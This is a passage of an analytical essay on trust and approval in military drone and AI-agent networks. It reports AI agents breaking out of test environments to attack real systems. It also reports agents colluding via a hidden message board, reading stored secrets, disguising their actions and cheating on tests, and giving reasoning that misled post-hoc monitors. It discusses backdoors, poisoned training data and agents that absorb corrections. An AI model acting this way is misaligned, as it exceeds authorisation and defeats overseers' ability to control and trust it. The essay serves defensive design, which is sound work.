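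It would also need a third curve, for nodes that the enemy captures and uses. The third design loses nothing when a station stops communicating, because that station's drones can report through the other one. But if both stations have full control of all twelve drones, an enemy who captures one station gains twelve drones instead of six. Letting each station receive reports from the other's drones, but not steer them, would keep the figures in the table and avoid most of that danger. A surviving crew could then only watch the other station's drones.

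## Who may order what, and how many must agree?

An enemy who captures station B gains whatever authority its crew had. The commander must therefore decide in advance how much each person or machine may do without asking permission, and which actions need the consent of several people. Armies and navies worked on both problems long before they had drones.

### Three styles of command

Under central control, the commander decides every significant action and subordinates carry it out. Under mission command, the commander states the aim and the limits, such as "stop vehicles from crossing the bridge until dawn, and fire nothing within 200 metres of the clinic", and leaves the method to subordinates. Under command by negation, subordinates announce what they are about to do and go ahead unless the commander stops them. The table shows what the example force loses under each style when one part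 becomes untrustworthy.

| Style | Commander's terminal captured | Link to the commander lost | Station B captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | Both stations obey false orders | Both stations stop and wait | The enemy can misuse six drones, but any move without an order stands out |
| Mission command | A false aim misleads both stations, though crews may question one that makes no sense | Both keep working towards the last aim, which may be out of date | The enemy has wide authority, and odd behaviour may pass for initiative |
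| Command by negation | The enemy can veto useful actions and let harmful ones through | Nobody can stop a mistake | The enemy acts until the commander notices and objects |

Central control makes most sense when the commander knows something that subordinates do not, such as that friendly special forces will cross a bridge in a civilian truck or that a ceasefire begins in an hour. If one wrong shot could widen a war, that knowledge justifies waiting for the commander's approval.

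The case for mission command starts from how little a distant commander knows. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* contrasts the military theorist Clausewitz, who thought friction spoils good plans, with Tolstoy, who thought commanders see patterns on the battlefield where none exist. If Tolstoy was right, central decisions would often be poor even with a perfect radio link. Crews who understand the aim can also keep working when the link fails, and they have some basis for doubting an order from a captured command post.

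Better software could help either style. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article from the US Army War College, argues that AI can reinforce mission command by making decisions clearer. That is plausible, but a video feed that informs a lieutenant also lets a general steer the lieutenant's drones from 1,000 kilometres away.

Command by negation mainly saves time. The US Navy uses it for the officers who defend a group of warships. A missile that appears 30 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres per second arrives in 100 seconds, which leaves little time to ask permission. The commander can also supervise many subordinates at once, because most of their actions need no reply.

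However, this style treats silence as consent. Suppose station B announces at 14:00 that it will strike a truck at 14:02. An enemy who wants the strike to go ahead only has to jam the link for those two minutes. The station could wait to start the countdown until the commander's terminal has automatically confirmed receipt. That removes this weakness, but a jammed link would then stop the strike, as it would under central control.

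A force can use different command styles for different actions. The crews in the example force could move and watch under mission command and evade an attack under command by negation, since they can usually correct a mistake in either case. For a strike, silence should count as a refusal.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear forces have the most experience with requiring consent. Their weapons should always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. These goals conflict because almost any lock that stops a thief can also stop the rightful crew, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma.

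Permissive action links, which serve the "never" side, are coded locks inside a nuclear weapon that keep it from arming until somebody enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, after members of Congress found American bombs on allied aircraft guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. The people holding the weapon don't have the code, so a mutinous crew or a thief gains much less by seizing it.

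The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical controls. Each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

The Minuteman system also requires agreement between centres. Published accounts describe squadrons of 50 missiles and five launch centres, in which two centres must normally send the launch command and any other centre can cancel it. A command from only one centre takes effect after a delay, unless another centre cancels it first. The designers combined a quorum with command by negation so that other centres could stop a rogue crew, but a sole surviving centre could still launch.

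The president can order a launch alone. The two-person rule is meant to ensure that crews carry out only genuine orders, so it offers no protection if the president is the untrustworthy node.

The "always" side has often won when the two conflicted. President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. Britain's missile submarines can fire without a code from London. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the missiles' unlock codes at eight zeros until 1977 to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this, and the public record doesn't settle it. A designer should still expect a unit to defeat any lock that it thinks will fail in battle.

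### What carries over to cheap drones

The most useful idea to borrow is a lock in the weapon itself. If drone 7's main computer checks the approvals, a captor who reprograms that computer can skip the check. A small separate chip in the warhead's arming circuit is harder to bypass. It could work like this:

1. Before the mission, staff give each warhead its own long random code and store only a hash of the code on the chip.
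2. They use secret sharing, as DRUID does with messages, to split the code into five shares, any three of which rebuild it, and give one share to each approver.
3. Approvers who agree to a strike send their shares, encrypted, directly to the chip. No other node ever sees the whole code.
4. The chip rebuilds the code, compares its hash with the stored one, and arms the warhead for a few minutes.

A captor who reads the chip's memory finds only the hash, and the code for drone 7 doesn't work on drone 8. But the lock protects a conventional warhead less well than a nuclear one. Setting off a nuclear warhead takes very precise timing, which its designers can keep from a thief, but a soldier who recovers drone 7 can cut out its explosive and attach a new detonator. The lock is still worth having because it prevents misuse over the radio and in flight.

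There are too many drones to give each one armed guards and a dedicated crew. If a force sends out 1,000 attack drones a day and two people each spend one minute approving every drone, approval takes about 33 person-hours a day. Approving drones in groups reduces this work. For example, three people might authorise all four armed drones in a group to attack military vehicles on one stretch of road until 15:00. This takes a quarter of the effort of approving each drone separately, but one mistaken approval releases four warheads.

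### How many approvals?

Suppose five people can approve a strike: the commander, a deputy, the crew chiefs at stations A and B, and an officer at a higher headquarters. Each has a 5 percent chance of being compromised and a 20 percent chance of being unreachable, and all these chances are independent.

An enemy can release a weapon by compromising as many approvers as the release requires. The chance that exactly three of the five are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113 percent, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three people from five. Adding the chances for four and five brings the total to about 0.12 percent. The force cannot release a weapon when too few approvers are reachable, and the same formula gives the chance of this with 20 percent in place of 5 percent.

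| Approvals required | Enemy can release wrongly | Force cannot release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 26.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 67.2% |

Moving from two approvals to three makes a wrongful release about 20 times less likely, a drop of 2.1 percentage points, but makes a failure to release almost nine times more likely, a rise of 5.1 points. If false and genuine orders are equally common, three approvals are better than two whenever a wrongful release is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a failure to release. Few commanders would dispute that it is at least that much worse for a strike near civilians. By the same reasoning, a fourth approval is worth adding only if a wrongful release is more than about 180 times as bad, which is much more plausible for a nuclear weapon than for a small drone.

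The 5.8 percent is somewhat optimistic because it applies only if compromised approvers still approve genuine orders. If they refuse, the chance of failure with three approvals rises to 9.3 percent.

Whether approvers fail independently matters more. If all five depend on the hilltop relay, and the 20 percent is the chance that the relay is down, the force fails to release 20 percent of the time, whether it requires one approval or five. Approvers that share a flaw, such as copies of one AI model, make the figures in the other column unreliable for the same reason.

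The table also applies to cancelling a strike. If any one approver can cancel, an enemy has a 22.6 percent chance of being able to block every strike. If two must agree, that chance falls to 2.3 percent, and the chance that too few approvers are reachable to stop a bad strike is 0.7 percent. Unlike the size of the Byzantine quorums that keep honest nodes consistent, the number of approvers who must agree has no single right value, so a force can set it separately for each kind of action.

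### Separating the camera, the approval and the trigger

Requiring several approvals adds little protection if everyone relies on the same report. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter. The captain told a superior on another ship that he intended to fire. The superior knew only what the captain had reported, and he concurred after telling him to warn the aircraft first. The missiles killed 290 people. The captain of a nearby frigate had judged from his own ship's sensors that the aircraft was no threat, but he had no part in the decision.

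Separation of duties means that no single node can carry out a dangerous task from start to finish. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustrated account of a fictional attack, divides the work into six stages: collecting data, surveillance, identification, selection, the strike and the assessment afterwards. For the example force, three divisions matter most:

- Sensing: Drone 3 reports a tank, and a second source that doesn't rely on drone 3's camera or software has to confirm it.
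- Approval: Three approvers look at the original pictures as well as the planning agent's label. They sign an authorisation that names the target, the area and an expiry time, but they cannot launch anything themselves.
- Firing: Drone 7 carries the warhead. Its arming chip stays locked without the approvers' shares, and its software may attack only the target that the authorisation names.

Each division limits the harm that a different bad node can do. If drone 3 lies, the second source may contradict it. A single compromised approver cannot reach the quorum alone. If an enemy controls drone 7, the locked warhead prevents an unapproved detonation. The enemy can still crash the drone into something, or aim it at the wrong target once the approvers have unlocked the warhead.

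Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would write part of this into American law. The bill would require human approval and a check of AI-generated targets against a source that isn't AI. The second requirement is more valuable, because a person who sees only the AI's output is in much the same position as the superior in the Vincennes case.

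Separation takes time and radio links. A drone that finds, chooses and attacks a target by itself can hit a vehicle that would be gone before three people had answered, and it keeps working under jamming. A force that requires separation will miss some targets that such a drone could hit.

### Should AI agents count as subordinates?

The planning agent in the example force only proposes targets and routes. Some officers want such agents to receive a mission and carry it out. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, makes the fullest case. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the Pentagon should treat AI agents as subordinates under mission command instead of as tools. The proposal has several parts:

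- Commanders state their intent and the limits, and agents choose the method, including when they are cut off.
- Agents qualify for each kind of mission by their results on similar tasks.
- Units hold and run their own copies of the models, so that a jammed link or a dispute with a supplier can't disable them.
- Commanders own every risk, because nobody can punish an agent.

Nichols draws on experience with dozens of agents that run on home computers, look for underpriced AI hardware to buy, and work within their instructions while their owner is out of contact. This shows that agents can pursue a stated aim unattended, but it is weak evidence about war, because nobody is trying to deceive these agents and a mistake costs Nichols only some money. Nichols concedes that experience with agents at home doesn't carry over to combat, and recommends starting with intelligence and cyber work and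 stopping short of physical force.

The proposed trial is sensibly small, with about six officers each commanding a unit of ten people and many agents for a year. They would test how their units cope with lost communications and keep records of model versions, orders, the tasks agents gave one another, and every human intervention.

Critics doubt that a commander can convey intent to a model reliably. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that autonomy has military value but warns that nobody can reliably predict how a trained model will behave outside its training conditions. Suppose a commander orders an agent to stop vehicles from crossing a bridge, and a bus full of refugees arrives. A lieutenant would know without being told that the commander didn't mean the bus. An agent may know it too, but the commander can't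 be sure until a similar case arises.

Nichols proposes qualifying agents task by task, which the evidence in the article both supports and undermines. In tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts. It also failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander therefore shouldn't judge an agent by one overall score. But battles regularly produce situations that nobody has tested for. If success on a very long task doesn't predict success on a very short one, a certificate for guarding bridges is weak evidence of how an agent will act when there are refugees on the bridge.

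The word "subordinate" raises another difficulty, because human subordinates have a duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order and an agent might not refuse one. That duty gives a force some protection when the commander's terminal is the bad node. Nichols removes the refusals that suppliers build into models, because they interfere with the mission, and then retests the models. The article proposes that military engineers do the same, train the models on the law of war, and have officials certify the result. Removing refusals could remove the protection that human subordinates provide, so the retest should include unlawful orders and check that the agent refuses them.

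The dispute over who answers for the result is partly legal. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) argues that people remain responsible whatever software they use, but that responsibility is harder to assign when bad data, a wrong output and a hurried operator all contribute. A commander can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' war crimes. That rule is hard to apply when the subordinate is a program, because a program cannot commit a crime. Nichols's principle that the commander owns every risk would therefore need a written rule to give it force. The principle could also be unfair to commanders, since agents may issue tasks that no human wrote or had time to read.

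No such rule works without records. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that the Pentagon, when asked about civilian deaths in strikes in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Even critics of the idea should want the logs that Nichols wants each unit to keep, because they would at least settle that question.

### Can people check targets at machine speed?

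American commanders present speed as the main benefit of AI in targeting. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told a House committee in May that AI had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces there, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reported on a tool built from AI agents and on continuing concerns about such agents' power and governance.

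Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls it. This distinction becomes unclear when a person approves the AI's proposals faster than anyone could examine them.

US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. According to Just Security, this was ten times what they could process before they had Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform.

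That rate alone doesn't show that anyone skipped the checks. If each target needs half an hour of one person's time, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or 21 people working around the clock for a day. A large headquarters can manage that. Requiring three separate approvers per target would raise the number to 63. At 20 seconds per target, one person could check all 1,000 in under six hours. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on some targets proposed by a system called Lavender; Israel's military maintained that its analysts checked targets independently. For the Iran campaign, the public figures don't include the number of reviewers or the time each one spent, and some of the targets may have been on file for years.

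Witnesses warned in Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control as AI takes a larger part in identifying targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for a hearing on the subject, lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a think tank, a governance institute and a university ethics centre, but no serving officer to explain how reviewers work in practice.

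Research on automation supports the witnesses' general point. People tend to defer to a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, especially under pressure. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) objects that standard tests of AI models reveal little about this deference, because they leave out the stress, haste and hierarchy of a military headquarters. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that human control has to suit the speed and scale of the operation and how much users can take in.

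Nobody has publicly attributed the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, to an AI error. The latest reporting indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, though the Pentagon had not published a finished investigation when Just Security described the case in July. If that reporting is right, the check worked but people under pressure overrode it, so the software can't be blamed for everything.

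Lawmakers have so far written rules mostly about whether a person must approve, with much less on how that approval should work. Nearly all of the six Senate bills that Just Security compared require some form of human control, but none fully defines it or specifies how much time a reviewer needs. House text described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* would extend Directive 3000.09 beyond autonomous weapons to software used to plan operations and develop targets. Tsotniashvili, a critic quoted by Oyer and O'Shaughnessy (2026), wants oversight to be "meaningful rather than ceremonial" and doubts that putting the directive into law will achieve this without ways to hold people accountable.

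Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, one of the Senate bills, has a test that a military could apply. It would require proof that an AI system used for force makes no more errors than trained people do. Maven would have failed in its early trials, when it identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow, while human analysts were right 84 percent of the time.

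A force could also test its reviewers. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could similarly add known wrong targets to the list, with a block that prevents any real strike on them, and count how many the reviewers approve. The result affects the choice of quorum. If honest approvers each miss one wrong target in ten, independently of one another, the chance that three of the five approve a false order rises from 0.12 percent to 2.4 percent. That is slightly higher than the chance with a quorum of two whose honest members catch every error.

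## Does a misaligned AI model need different defences from a hacked machine?

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton thinks a misaligned AI model does not need different defences from a hacked machine. He runs the Defense Information Systems Agency, which operates many of the Pentagon's networks, and he also runs the command that defends them. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stanton called the incident "eye-opening" but said "it doesn't matter if it was intentional or not", because the same defences stop an AI system from gaining access in either case (Harper, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*, 2026).

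Many defences work the same way whether the model is misaligned or the machine has been hacked. The geofence monitor brakes equally hard for a badly trained neural network and a hijacked one, and the arming chip stays locked in either case until enough approvers send their shares. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication matter as much as ever.

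But Stanton was talking about a system that tries to get in. A commander who deploys an AI agent has already given it access. Stanton himself told the same conference that the Pentagon must automate changes to its networks and conduct cyber defence "agentically" to keep pace with attackers who use AI. An agent doing this work would need permission to change the firewalls and enforcement points that are supposed to contain intruders.

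### What changes when the model is already inside

An outsider has to steal credentials, and the theft may set off an alarm. The planning agent already holds valid ones.

The two problems also need different fixes. If an enemy hacks station B, the crew can restart it from clean software and change its keys. Restarting doesn't fix a misaligned planning agent, because the clean copy is misaligned too and will pass attestation. The commander has to replace the model, have somebody retrain it, or reduce what it may do.

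An AI agent also interprets orders instead of just executing them, as when it must decide whether an order to stop vehicles applies to a bus full of refugees. An enemy can influence that interpretation with false reports, without breaking any cryptographic signature. The agent then does the wrong thing even though the commander's order is genuine.

Finally, the same model may run on every node, in which case every node shares the model's flaws. Under the 3f + 1 rule, the example force of seventeen nodes can tolerate five nodes that send false messages, but a flaw in a model that runs on all twelve drones could cause all twelve to send them.

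### Five approvers with one flaw

The earlier quorum calculation gave a 0.12 percent chance of a wrongful release when three of five approvers had to agree and each had an independent 5 percent chance of being compromised. Suppose instead that AI models fill all five posts and share one flaw, such as mistaking a certain type of civilian truck for a missile launcher. If 5 percent of the trucks are of that type, all five models will wrongly approve a strike on those trucks, so the chance of a wrongful release is 5 percent whether the force requires one approval or five.

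A partly shared flaw is nearly as bad. Suppose each approver errs 5 percent of the time, with one percentage point coming from a shared flaw and the rest independent. If three of the five approvals are required, the chance of a wrongful release is 1.06 percent, about nine times the earlier figure. Requiring all five lowers it only to 1 percent, because extra approvals don't reduce the shared part.

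One possible remedy is to use different programs, which engineers have tried since the late 1970s under the name N-version programming. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the versions vote on each answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and each version ran on a million test inputs.

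Six of the programs never failed, and most of the others were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as independence would predict, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once. The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem without copying one another.

Majority voting still helped. The published failure counts imply that a random trio of versions would fail about 19 times less often than an average single version, compared with more than 600 times less often if the failures had been independent. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment covered only one problem, so the factor of ten may not hold elsewhere, but it shows that nobody should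 assume independence without measuring it.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that interest in the method has returned because language models write programs cheaply. But if one model writes every version, the versions probably share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Language models are likely to err on the same questions because their developers train them on much of the same text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

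Under a standard formula, n voters with average correlation r are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. The nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 votes, and five approvers with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.95. Adding more models cannot raise the figure above 1/r, or about 2.6. The equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

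People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion. This is much less of a problem in mathematics. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 problems to 67 models from 21 suppliers, and every model failed on the same 17, or about 5 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. The average correlation between pairs of models predicted less than half the observed rate, so a designer who measures only pairs will underestimate how often the whole group fails. It is safer to count the cases in which every model is wrong.

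A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three companies' models, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Those models are now old, but the first paper's finding on accuracy gives little reason to expect newer ones to differ more.

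Would it help to buy the second approver from a different supplier? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on 15 models with true and false claims. They start from an exact formula. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

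Two approvers that each err 5 percent of the time will both err 0.25 percent of the time if their errors are independent. In one of the team's tests, which read the models' internal signals, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, both approvers would err about 2.0 and 1.5 percent of the time, respectively. Two models from the same family would also reach about 1.5 percent if each had a 4 percent error rate. A different supplier is therefore worth having only if its model is about as accurate. Gorbett and colleagues measured almost no benefit in practice from mixing families. With one method, shared acceptance of false claims was 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another, it was 8.4 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them.

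Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require the tester to know the correct answers. The tester asks each model to judge a claim and, separately, its opposite, for example that a column is moving towards the bridge and that it is moving away. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. A headquarters could run this check easily, but it would miss the error if both models consistently accepted the same false claim and rejected its opposite.

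None of these studies used target images, so their percentages do not carry over directly to a strike, but they give reason to doubt that five AI approvers provide five independent opinions. An AI approver is better paired with a check that fails for different reasons, such as a radar track, a fixed list of protected sites, or a person who looks at the original pictures before seeing the model's answer.

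### What models did in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both had models break into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, and it later found a fourth case. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

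Anthropic first treated these cases mainly as operational failures, because the models kept stating that the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment and identified two faults in the models. Their reasoning was biased, in that they read the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they pursued the task recklessly.

The three cases Anthropic studied closely differed in ways that matter for defence. When researchers replayed the most serious one with stronger signs that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it could attack because the company was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. It went ahead much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An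 internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but in most replays it kept going.

An agent may thus treat an open connection as permission, which strengthens the case for narrow credentials and for orders that state what is off limits. None of the original instructions named the systems in scope. Explicit limits would probably have restrained Opus 4.7, but the Mythos 5 replays show that a commander cannot rely on such limits alone.

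Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. Monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably did so. A set of monitors that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real. A commander who asks the planning agent to explain itself could be misled in the same way, so checks on a strike should rely on what the agent does and on evidence it did not write.

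These cases were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven test runs of this severity, all in exercises where the model was told to hack something and the usual cyber safeguards were off. We can't estimate from this how often a planning agent would misbehave. The assessment is also Anthropic's own, although the company has given METR, the testing organisation, access for an independent investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions without the configuration mistake, in a separate test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

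The Hugging Face incident also involved cooperation between OpenAI's test agents, which the company had meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were trying to cheat on the test. Early on, they built a message board without exploiting any flaw. They used shared credentials that OpenAI had issued to them for another purpose, so an access check would have found the credentials valid.

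Coordination between agents is worse than shared error for a network that relies on voting, which depends on each agent judging separately. If the agents can communicate through a shared store or relay, one can persuade the others. Some of OpenAI's agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents that check one another should have separate credentials and no common place to leave messages.

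Impossible tasks made the behaviour much more likely. The 22 percent of the test's tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. One of the Anthropic incidents began after a model had tried and failed to abort its task. A military agent will face the same pressure when a commander orders it to find launchers in a valley that has none. It needs an easy way to report that it cannot do the job, and staff should not score it by the number of targets it finds.

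An agent should also not be able to write the only log of its own conduct. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see, though the two accounts may concern different records. The agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

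People missed chances to stop it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The intrusion into Hugging Face came two weeks later. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Its plan now includes changes to training as well as tighter networks. That is hard to reconcile with Stanton's view that the cause makes no difference. The network defences used against a hacked machine might also have contained the agents, but strengthening them does not change how the next model behaves inside the network.

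Both companies point out that the safeguards on their released products would have blocked much of this. OpenAI found that its usual product instructions and software could reduce the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. A military that removes a supplier's restrictions, as Nichols proposes for AI subordinates, would have to replace that protection with its own.

### Poisoned training data

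An enemy can also make a model untrustworthy before anyone installs it, by planting material in its training data. This might create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a particular trigger. The enemy then has some control over the model, but on the network the model resembles a misaligned one, because it passes attestation and may have excellent results on ordinary tests.

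In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a simple backdoor in a model. The number was roughly the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones had trained on far more text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would become harder as models grew. The backdoor was harmless and only made the model produce nonsense when triggered. The study did not show that so few documents could plant a behaviour as complicated as sparing one type of vehicle, or that the result holds for the largest models.

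Filtering training data may not catch every problem. In a 2025 study of what they called subliminal learning, researchers trained one model on another's output and found that it picked up the other's preferences, even when the output was only lists of numbers. The effect appeared when the two models came from the same base model. A force that uses one model to train smaller ones for its drones could therefore spread a hidden fault without any suspicious text in the data.

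In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for signs of backdoors in models whose files can be inspected. It works best on triggers that always produce the same output, so a clean scan is useful but does not rule out a backdoor. A military buyer should also ask the supplier where the training data came from, and should limit the model's permissions in case the answer is wrong.

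### Can a force trust the supplier?

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for firms that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

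The department argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations, and its lawyers said Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. Anthropic replied that it could not do so once the model was running on the government's systems, and that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Nobody produced evidence of sabotage. For a network designer, the more useful lesson is that a contract dispute can cause a common-mode failure by taking one model away from every headquarters that uses it. A force could not count on six months' notice of this in wartime.

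A supplier's restrictions can also prevent a team from using a model when it is urgently needed. According to SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Hugging Face could not use commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic to analyse the July attack afterwards because their safety restrictions blocked the work. It had to use another model. A military cyber team would want to discover such refusals in an exercise and have a second model ready.

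A force that runs its own copy of a model is protected if the supplier withdraws the model or changes it without notice. But the force is still exposed to any backdoor or training fault already in the copy, and it gets improvements later. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. A force that had stayed on Mythos 5 for stability would have kept the higher rate.

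### Sahoo's framework

Most of the defences so far treat a node as either trusted or not. In *The Controllability Trap* (March 2026), Sahoo proposes measuring how much control a commander has over AI agents from minute to minute. Sahoo identifies six ways to lose control and gives a measure for each.

| Failure | What it might look like in the example force | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent takes "stop vehicles" to include ambulances | How closely its reading of test orders matches the intended meaning |
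| Correction absorption | The agent acknowledges a correction and carries on much as before | Actual change in behaviour divided by the intended change |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the commander's judgement | Largest gap between the agent's and the commander's stated confidence |
| Commitment irreversibility | Many small permitted steps add up to something nobody can undo | Share left of a budget for irreversible actions |
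| State divergence | The commander's picture of what the agent is doing goes out of date | Time since the last confirmed update |
| Cascade severance | Drones react to one another's odd behaviour and stop taking orders | Share of drones that answer test commands and follow their last orders |

Each of the six measures becomes a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is full control. The control quality score is the lowest of the six, on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest part. The score determines which of five response levels applies. The last column of this table gives the share of the irreversibility budget that puts an agent at each level if the other five measures are at 1. It is derived from the formula and does not appear in Sahoo.

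| Score | Level | What the agents may do | Budget spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission | Under 20% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Continue, with more frequent checks | 20–40% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Take only reversible actions, with the budget frozen | 40–60% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Hold position and ask before each action | 60–80% |
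| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return, hold or power down | Over 80% |

Two features suit a misaligned model particularly well. Software outside the agent restricts it by removing its tools, so the agent cannot argue its way past the restrictions. The system also tests whether the agent still obeys by occasionally sending control probes, which are small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders.

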